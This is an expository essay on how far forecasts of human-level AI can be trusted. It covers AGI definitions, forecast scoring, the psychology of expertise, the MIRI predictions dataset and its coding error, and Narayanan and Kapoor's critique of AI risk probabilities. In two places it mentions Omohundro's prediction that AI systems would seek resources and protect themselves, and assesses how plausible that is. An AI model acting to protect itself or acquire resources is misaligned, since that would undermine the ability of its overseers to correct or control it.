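# How far forecasts of human-level AI can be trusted, compared with predictions in the social sciences

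## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are judged

Since the 1950s, scientists, philosophers and journalists have predicted when human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), researchers at institutes that study the risks of advanced AI, argued in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* that such predictions deserve less confidence than any prediction in the social sciences. Some writers find that too harsh and others not harsh enough. Their disagreement stems from a more general one about whether science can help predict when people will invent something new.

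### Dates, conditions and behaviour

A timeline forecast is a date by which someone expects human-level AI or, more usefully, a probability for each date. A single date leaves out most of what the forecaster thinks. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. Later that year they added a note clarifying that they had thought 2027 the most likely single year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for human-level AI), but that their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They therefore thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

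Surveys can collect the fuller kind of forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. For each milestone, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

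Even a forecast with probabilities attached needs careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel of experts about a commercial AI system that meets two conditions. It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Supposing that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A headline would give the date as 2050. But that date assumes AGI comes this century, and once the other 20% is back in the sum, the chance by 2050 is only about 40% and even odds come somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since medians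 of separate answers don't multiply exactly.)

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish timelines from conditional predictions, which have the form "if A, then B". One of their examples is Robin Hanson's claim that human-level AI, if it were easy to copy and cheap to run, would cause mass unemployment. This claim doesn't imply anything about when such AI will exist, and nobody can check it if such AI is never built. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) collected conditional predictions in a pilot survey. It asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions) to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if each of several hypothetical AI results came true.

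Claims about how a human-level AI would behave are separate from forecasts of when it will arrive, and either can be right when the other is wrong. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems in general would show certain behaviours, some of them dangerous. He could be right about that without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. Distrusting timelines is therefore not a reason to dismiss warnings about behaviour, which rest on other arguments.

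### One name for several events

The test for AGI used by the panel is strict, and the panel's median expert expects AI to take decades to pass it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used a much looser test in their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and concluded that AI had already passed it. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where the four scholars work, their test requires more than superficial competence in each of many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It does not require a body, profitability, perfection or mastery of every field, and the last two are excluded because no individual human has either.

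Economic definitions, about doing people's jobs, differ from cognitive ones, about having people's abilities, but researchers who use cognitive definitions also disagree with each other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also used a cognitive definition, requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. It scored GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory as a glaring weakness, only months before the *Nature* comment declared the question of AGI's arrival settled. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied to that comment that success on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions, does not amount to general intelligence.

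Definitions based on jobs depend on thresholds that the forecaster chooses. In a 2016 review of AI timelines, Luke Muehlhauser gave one such definition, a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of these numbers changes the event being forecast. A machine that did a lawyer's work for a thousand times a lawyer's pay would meet Muehlhauser's cost limit but far exceed the panel's. A machine that could do all office work but not wire a house might pass the panel's test, but it would fail the one Grace and colleagues used, which covers every task, including physical ones. In surveys, the choice of wording can shift the expected date by decades.

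Some forecasters therefore split the milestone. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes a "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from a "full AGI", which can also achieve exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories. He expects full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

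Transformative AI is a different target. The term means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it matches people at everything. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which popularised the term, found that most newcomers misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound ordinary. Because the definition depends on consequences, AI can meet it years after the necessary capabilities first exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, distinguishes the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment and from measurable change in society. The researchers point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects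 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

A forecast can't be scored without a definition of what it predicts. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich is better than most about accountability. He grades his predictions every year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich does not define AGI, so it is unclear what anyone will grade this prediction against. A month before Benaich published, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, had declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that Huang gave no definition or test either. In Huang's view, the prediction had come true before Benaich made it, whereas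 in the expert panel's view it is probably decades early.

### Probabilities and scores

A person who gives human-level AI a 30% chance by 2035 is stating a degree of confidence. The years to 2035 will happen only once, so nobody can measure that chance by counting how often the event occurs. One way to interpret the number is as a bet in which she should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if human-level AI arrives by 2035.

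Whether such numbers deserve attention depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcomes are known. Human-level AI can arrive at most once, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts of it. Any evidence of calibration therefore has to come from a forecaster's record on other questions.

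Calibration is also not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. The Brier score takes in both faults, bad calibration and uninformative forecasts. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average over the questions. Lower is better. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the same three questions:

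| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in March? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the government lose the by-election? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Will the rail strike end by Friday? | Yes (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.10** | | **0.27** |

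Ben came closer on two of the three questions, but his score is much worse because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. He would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which always scores 0.25. Three questions are too few to show that Ana is the better forecaster, since she may have been lucky with the strike.

The same arithmetic works on a timeline forecast, one date at a time. The forecast from the survey of AI researchers was a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027. That forecast adds a squared gap of 0.01 if they cannot do so by then, and 0.81 if they can. A forecast of 1% would score slightly better in the first case and worse in the second. If a single date passes without such machines, the scores therefore give very little evidence of whether a forecaster was sensible or complacent.

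To estimate a probability, forecasters often start with a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the one at hand. They then find the base rate, which is how often the event happened within that class. If 4 of a city's last 20 metro lines opened on time, 20% is a reasonable first guess for the next one, which forecasters can then adjust for whatever is special about that line.

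Choosing a reference class for AI is difficult. Someone forecasting transformative AI might take the definition literally and count past transitions of that size. There have been two, the agricultural and the industrial, in roughly ten thousand years, or about a 2% chance per century. Someone else might count the technical goals that a large, well-funded research field has pursued for decades, and would surely get a much higher figure. Both are using base rates correctly. Their estimates differ only because they chose different classes, and base rates can't show which class is right.

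### Accuracy, justification and method

People arguing about AI timelines tend to mix up whether a forecast is accurate, whether the forecaster is justified in making it, and whether the forecaster reached it by scientific method. A forecast can meet one of these standards and fail another. A gambler who is 95% sure of red, and wins, was accurate without being justified. A doctor who gives a patient a 90% chance of recovery on good evidence was justified, even if the patient dies. Justification depends on the evidence and reasoning the forecaster had at the time, whereas accuracy depends on what happens afterwards and, for probabilities, can be judged only over many cases.

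The scientific method is one way to justify a belief. It involves stating a hypothesis that could turn out false, testing it, by experiment where possible, and revising it in light of the results. Many reasonable beliefs are justified in other ways. Juries and historians, for example, reach conclusions about events that nobody can repeat, and some of those conclusions are very secure. Some cases fall in between, such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as an extrapolation from past data, with no account of what drove the trend, yet Armstrong and Sotala call it a wildly successful prediction. Nobody tested it with an experiment on the chip industry, but each new generation of chips could have proved it wrong.

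Armstrong and Sotala begin their case against AI forecasts with method. They argue that readers should have less confidence in these forecasts because predictors are describing a machine that nobody has built, and so have few chances to test a hypothesis and correct it. A critic could agree that tests are scarce but argue that other kinds of reasoning justify a probability well enough. Another could dispute the scarcity, since measurable progress in AI might supply tests every few months. Evidence against one of these objections may not affect the other.

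### What low confidence means

Becoming less sure when human-level AI will arrive can mean giving more probability to early dates as well as late ones. People easily miss this because "I wouldn't be confident about that" often means "I doubt it" in everyday speech, so with AI timelines they hear "not for a long time". Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that human-level AI will come between 2040 and 2050, and gives a 5% chance that it will come earlier and 5% that it will come later or never. A colleague persuades her that she knows much less than she thought, and she cuts the 90% to 40%. If she divides the other 50 points evenly between the two sides, the chance of arrival before 2040 rises from 5% to 30%. She might have good reasons to move most of the probability later, but she would need an argument about AI as well as her own ignorance. The case is different when someone has said "90% by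 2030", because that range already includes every earlier date, and lost confidence can only move probability to later ones.

Muehlhauser is a good example of how to state low confidence. In 2016 he asked what was known about timelines and answered "Very little". He gave a 70% interval of something like 10 to 120 years, or 2026 to 2136, and called it unstable. Forecasters err in both directions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions against the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow.

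## The argument that AI forecasts deserve less confidence than social science

Armstrong and Sotala compare AI forecasts with social science in a single paragraph, which begins with the claim that empirical evidence separates true predictions from false ones better than anything else, and that expert opinion comes "nowhere close". Social scientists have some of this evidence because they use the scientific method and can repeat some of their experiments, though their predictions are more contentious and less reliable than those of physicists. A psychologist who thinks that people save more when their employer enrols them in a pension automatically can test this at one firm, and another psychologist can repeat the test at another.

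Forecasters cannot test a human-level AI because none exists, and in 2012 nobody knew how to build one or whether it was possible. Social science predictions already deserve little confidence, and Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should treat any AI prediction as "less likely than any social science prediction".

They then call this "somewhat over-harsh". Some AI predictions can be tested. For example, the plan to copy a human mind by scanning a brain and simulating the scan on a computer implies checkable intermediate results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has also made many predictions about technology on the way to human-level AI, and anyone can look up how those turned out. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that some evidence exists but very little, so people mostly have to trust experts.

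The argument assumes that, apart from having fewer tests, AI is about as hard to predict as social science. When Armstrong posted a short version online while working on the paper, one reader pointed out that social science might be contentious for reasons that don't apply to AI, but could not think of any. For timelines, the assumption looks safe. MIRI, the research institute that commissioned Armstrong and Sotala's data, lists events that could speed up or delay AI in *When Will AI Be Created?*, including a societal collapse, a public loss of appetite for machines more powerful than people, and a race between governments like the one that followed Sputnik. A social scientist would struggle to predict any of these, and an AI timeline requires predicting them as well as when an unsolved technical problem will be solved.

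### When experts predict well

If people have to rely on experts, it matters whether this is a task experts are good at. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise. Those who studied decisions kept finding that experts made poor ones, while cognitive scientists found experts better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau thought both were right about the people they had studied. The first group had mostly looked at fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and the second at fields whose subject matter holds still, such as physics. He concluded that performance depends heavily on the task, and drew up a list of the features that matter:

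| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge is static | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on it |
| The problem is more predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
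| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala admit that some rows of the table are hard to apply, since it is unclear, for example, whether a human-level AI is a thing or a kind of behaviour. The only clear point they find in favour of AI timelines is that everyone expects some of them to be wrong. They give most weight to feedback, which forecasters of human-level AI almost never get.

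In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explain why feedback matters so much. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had mostly studied people whose intuition works, and they were surprised to agree about most of it. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, using signs they can't at first describe. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because share prices already reflect whatever useful information is public.

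AI forecasters fail the second condition because nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so nobody has had the chance to learn what the years before it look like. It is an open question whether AI progress is regular enough to meet the first condition, though people who extrapolate from measured trends think it is. Skill in building AI does not make up for the lack of practice in forecasting its arrival. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often expert in one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors, for example, can be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. An AI researcher might likewise be excellent at judging which design will work but poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. She might not notice this weakness, because people can feel as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

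All this concerns unaided judgement, which forecasters don't have to rely on. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman and Klein also describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, then applied those weights to new patients. The resulting formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the weights the same way every time.

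Something similar happened in computer chess. At the 1989 world championship for chess programs, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. One gave the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early and 29 too late, including one who said it would never happen. MIRI points out that people who simply extended the trend in chess programs' strength got almost exactly the right date. Armstrong and Sotala therefore advise forecasters to break the problem into parts and build explicit models. But Goldberg had hundreds of diagnoses to work with, and chess programs had progressed steadily for two decades towards a precisely defined goal. Nobody has shown that a particular score on any test would mean that human-level AI has arrived.

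The psychology also doesn't establish how unreliable AI forecasts are. AI Impacts, a project that researches AI timelines, notes in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that experts are notorious for predicting poorly, though they can predict chemical reactions and they predicted the Higgs boson. AI looks like one of the harder subjects to predict, and the project guessed that AI forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

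### Ninety-five dates

To see how forecasters had done in practice, Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. These came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, his estimate of when the person expected human-level AI.

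If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year; if they gave a range, he took the middle; and for a group of experts, he took the median date. Some people had predicted something a little below human level or far above it. He used their dates unchanged, reasoning that there were few of either kind and about the same number of each. Other cases required judgement. If someone wrote in 1990 that AI would come "within thirty years", the date might be 2020 or, read as a range, 2005.

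AI Impacts later tried to fix this last problem when it cleaned up the data and published it as the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be coded 50 years apart, though people probably mean much the same by both. AI Impacts instead recorded the last date at which each statement implied that AI was less likely than not, and the first date at which it implied that AI was more likely than not. This method has oddities too, since someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as saying 3000. The project also removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. The median under Armstrong's coding stayed at 2030, and AI Impacts' two measures gave medians of 2033 and 2037. The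 choice of coding therefore can't explain much of what Armstrong and Sotala found.

Experts' forecasts of human-level AI commonly differed by fifty years. This is good evidence against individual forecasts, even before we know who was right. If one expert says 2020 and another says 2070, at least one of them is off by 25 years or more. The disagreement is weaker evidence against the forecasts taken together, because a wide spread of dates might accurately reflect how uncertain the date is.

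Armstrong and Sotala also tested an old joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found practically no correlation between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was.

The other joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, fits the data better. Of 62 forecasts labelled as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. Such a cluster would be worrying if it persisted for decades, because it would suggest that forecasters weren't learning from events. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of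 one another, which left forecasters little time to learn, and about two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside the 16-to-25-year range.

Armstrong and Sotala looked at the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, and found an "uncanny similarity" between these failures and the rest. They suspected that newer forecasters were repeating the old mistakes. The similarity is poor evidence of this. A 1970 forecast that AI would take 100 years could not have failed by 2012, so a list of failures will consist mostly of short forecasts, regardless of the reasoning behind them. Fifteen forecasts is also a very small sample for comparing the shapes of two graphs.

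Such a database also has a selection problem because, as MIRI notes, people who think AI is imminent are more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. A 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie makes the early record look much better. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, the experts most often answered "more than 50 years", meaning after 2023, and by most definitions they were right. But that answer was easy to get right because it had no upper limit.

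### The mistake in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everybody else's, came from a mistake. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. It did have a column headed "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. 62 predictions had that label and 33 didn't, the same as the paper's numbers of "experts" and "non-experts", which suggests that the paper had used this column to separate the two groups.

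The label marked predictions that rested on an expert's say-so without further reasons. Experts who gave a gut feeling went in one group, along with non-experts who relied on experts, and experts who gave an argument went in the other. Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and two other well-known people were in both groups. As Grace remarks, it is less surprising that experts and non-experts make similar predictions "when they are literally the same people". These repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data, and she judged about ten entries to be obviously in the wrong group. The label was therefore still related to expertise, but too loosely to support the conclusion that experts and non-experts predict alike.

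Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers:

| Group | Forecast AI in 10 to 25 years | Forecast AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ, although the numbers are small. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts counted only 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups. The difference also doesn't show that any group is good at forecasting. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, which would make AGI researchers optimistic even if they knew nothing special about dates. Their predictions are also closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. If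 both kinds of researcher count as experts, the new table adds to the evidence that experts disagree.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake but argued that the overall conclusion still held, because experts still disagreed widely, many old predictions had still failed, and the psychology of expertise had nothing to do with the spreadsheet. That seems right, though the failed predictions are weaker evidence than the other two because they come from a small and lopsided sample. The disagreement and the psychology both count against trusting any one expert's date. But the error invalidates the direct evidence that AI researchers know no more about timelines than journalists do. Even a correct comparison might not have settled that, because journalists may get their dates from researchers, as AI Impacts points out.

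### Five famous predictions

Two years after the first paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the mistaken finding, which nobody had yet corrected. It also included new assessments of how believable five well-known predictions should have seemed when they were made and, in some cases, how they had turned out.

Some of the best-qualified people of the time wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They included the founder of information theory and the designer of a mass-produced computer. They thought that ten men working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Their plan was detailed and sensible but far too optimistic. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who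 had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He predicted that the excitement would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. He was right about both for decades, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.

A careful reader in 1965 would have believed the computer scientists over Dreyfus. This case supports the original argument better than the database does. When people can't test forecasts, they rely on the forecasters' credentials, and here the credentials favored the forecasters who turned out to be wrong. It is only one pair of predictions, though, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that believing outsiders as a rule would be worse.

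Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009 that could be checked. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged in random order, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive given how specific many of the predictions were. Kurzweil's own reviews had credited him with 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues took the gap as a sign that he made poor use of feedback, and that his model of steady exponential progress in computing deserved more trust than his judgement.

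The other two cases were philosophical. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could behave exactly like a person who understands Chinese without understanding the language. Armstrong and colleagues drew from his paper the prediction that AI built by manipulating labelled symbols, the main approach of the time, would not succeed, and they counted it as correct. Steve Omohundro claimed that AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves. Armstrong and colleagues considered it "nearly certainly true" that AI systems could behave this way, but thought the claim that they very likely would needed further assumptions.

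### "Less likely" and "any"

It can't be literally true that every AI prediction is less likely than every social-science prediction, because the probabilities of a prediction and its negation add up to 100%. At least one of "human-level AI will exist by 2050" and "human-level AI will not exist by 2050" must therefore be at least 50% likely. Likewise, at least one of "unemployment will rise next year" and "unemployment will not rise next year" must be at most 50% likely. So whatever the evidence, some AI prediction is at least as likely as some social-science prediction.

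Armstrong and colleagues word the claim better in their 2014 paper, where they say that AI predictions are "more uncertain" than those of even the softest sciences. This makes it a claim about how far to trust the forecaster. If a labour economist and an AI researcher each say they are 90% sure of something, the economist's 90% should count for more. The same discount applies to an AI researcher who is 90% sure that human-level AI won't arrive by 2050, so this wording avoids the problem with opposites.

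The word "any" is harder to defend, because there are exceptions on both sides. One person who replied to Armstrong's post was pretty sure that a human-level AI would think that 1+1 equals 2, which is more confidence than economists have in exchange rate forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues' verdict on Omohundro, "nearly certainly true", is also more than most social scientists can say of their predictions. On the social science side, Kahneman and Klein call the long-term forecasting of political events "simply impossible", based on Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. A political scientist who describes the world order of 2060 is also talking about something that doesn't exist yet and that nobody can experiment on, and it's hard to see why she deserves more trust than someone who gives a date for AI.

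The argument holds for the kinds of social science forecast that people have tested. For example, once a dozen cities have tried a small charge for plastic bags, a forecast of how shoppers in another city will react to one deserves much more confidence than any AI timeline of similar precision.

It's also doubtful that reliable prediction depends on the scientific method. Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and chess masters, but poor performance among clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, who have whole scientific disciplines behind them. Livestock judges don't need controlled experiments, because they learn from seeing many animals. Astronomers can't experiment on the sun and moon either, but they predict eclipses centuries ahead using a theory that observation has repeatedly confirmed. Experiments are one good way to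 find errors, but there are others. If the argument is about feedback instead of the scientific method, it still counts against AI timelines, which have had hardly any feedback. But forecasters could get some by predicting nearer events and checking their accuracy.

Several people who answered Armstrong's post thought he had shown less than he claimed. One summed up his argument as saying that lots of people talk rubbish about AI, so most existing predictions aren't very certain. That would show only that few people had predicted AI well, not that it is hard to predict. The reply was that much of it is rubbish because nobody has a good way to predict AI. This may well be true, but the database can't show it, because careless forecasts would look the same whether careful ones were impossible or nobody had bothered to make them. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many forecasters hadn't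 tried the better methods available to them. The argument that the task itself is hard has to rest on the psychology of expertise and on the possibility that AI needs new insights as well as routine effort.

Another critic objected that people don't need science in order to reason, and that reasoning is all anyone has while there is no human-level AI to experiment on. The critic also complained that Armstrong had ignored intention. Many statements about future AI concern what its designers will make it do, and an architect can be confident that her next building will have ten floors without running any trials. This is a fair point about an AI's properties, but it helps much less with timelines, because architects can predict how many floors a building will have much better than when it will be finished.

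Armstrong agreed that he had offered few details about forecasters' methods, and explained that the vast majority of forecasts had no method to describe. He called the post "unjustified snark" but stood by the general sentiment, especially for timelines, and said there were reasons to suspect that even forecasts made with better methods were barely better than guesswork.

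## The view that AI forecasts lack the grounds for any usable probability

Armstrong and Sotala thought there was a little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and that people mostly had to trust experts for the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, were more skeptical of a different forecast, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argued that nobody has given a good enough reason to believe any particular figure, so governments should not act on the figures. Only some steps of their argument also apply to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

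Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, object to the evidence behind AI forecasts, though they accept that it could improve. They have no objection in principle to putting a probability on a one-off event, and they do not claim, as the philosopher Karl Popper did, that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

### Cases, theories and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% has only three ways to answer a sceptic who asks why it isn't 1%. She can point to past cases, as an insurer does when it prices a policy using the accidents of similar drivers. She can use a theory she and the sceptic both trust. Or she can say the number is her own judgement, and that her judgement has been good before.

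Past cases are a better guide to a future event when both come from similar processes. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses, but that is good enough to run an insurance company. Geopolitics is harder. No country had left the euro when people began to ask whether Greece would, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

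Narayanan and Kapoor accept that Greece's exit might be about as unusual as geopolitical events get, but they think extinction by AI is far more unusual. People have tried to estimate its probability from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. In their view, none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of one.

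A good theory can make up for missing cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing he doesn't know is which one. For a real example, take asteroids. No one has ever recorded an impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and they can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the relationship between an asteroid's size and how often one that size hits the Earth. Data from nuclear weapons tests, plus some physics, then gives a rough idea of how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

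This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The future of AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a trusted theory of either. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a failed attempt is about human-level AI. Several forecasters have estimated how much computing it would need by assuming it would match the human brain, and then guessing how much computing the brain does. Both the assumption and the guess are far less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation.

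That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Estimates of the risk do vary by orders of magnitude, even among participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who spent months trying to persuade each other. They also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. When it showed people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. These were members of the public, not trained forecasters, and the examples may have nudged them towards tiny numbers. Still, the answers would not have differed this much if people had a real estimate in mind.

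### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record can justify a probability she can't explain. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her. Even if her skill transferred to new subjects, her record on ordinary questions would be very weak evidence of how well she estimates tiny probabilities.

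Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who each answer a different set of yes-or-no questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know all of them. F reports the true probabilities. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true chance is one in a million, G says one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times too high. It would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion under Brier scoring.

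The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and all others score below it. On a question where the true chance is 0.5%, the scores are:

| Outcome | F says 0.5% | G says 1% | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event doesn't happen | −0.005 | −0.010 | F, by 0.005 |
| The event happens | −5.30 | −4.61 | G, by 0.69 |

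Out of a thousand such questions, about 995 events won't happen, and F gains about 5 points on them. She loses about 3.5 points on the five that do, so she finishes about 1.5 points ahead of G, or 0.0015 per question. If eight of the events happen instead of five, G finishes ahead.

F's advantage is even smaller than this suggests, because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions. She gains an average of about 0.000025 per question, while luck can easily move the score on a single question by several tenths. A hundred times as many questions make the effect of luck only ten times smaller, so it takes about a hundred million questions before luck shrinks to roughly the size of F's advantage. With the Brier score, it takes even more, because squaring makes a tiny gap much smaller.

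Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks, this is "simply empirically undetectable". The figure of a hundred million questions comes partly from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would tie on 99% of them, and luck on those would not affect the comparison. A rough calculation then puts the number needed at about a hundred thousand, of which only about a thousand would concern rare events. An examiner who could identify those thousand could ask only them. G's forecasts would imply that about ten of the events should happen, and F's would imply about five. If the true chances were all one in a million, a few hundred of these questions would be enough to show that G overestimates them.

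Nobody runs forecasting tournaments like this, though, so the records people cite don't show who is good at estimating small probabilities. And a forecaster could pass a test on lightning strikes and lottery draws without understanding anything about AI.

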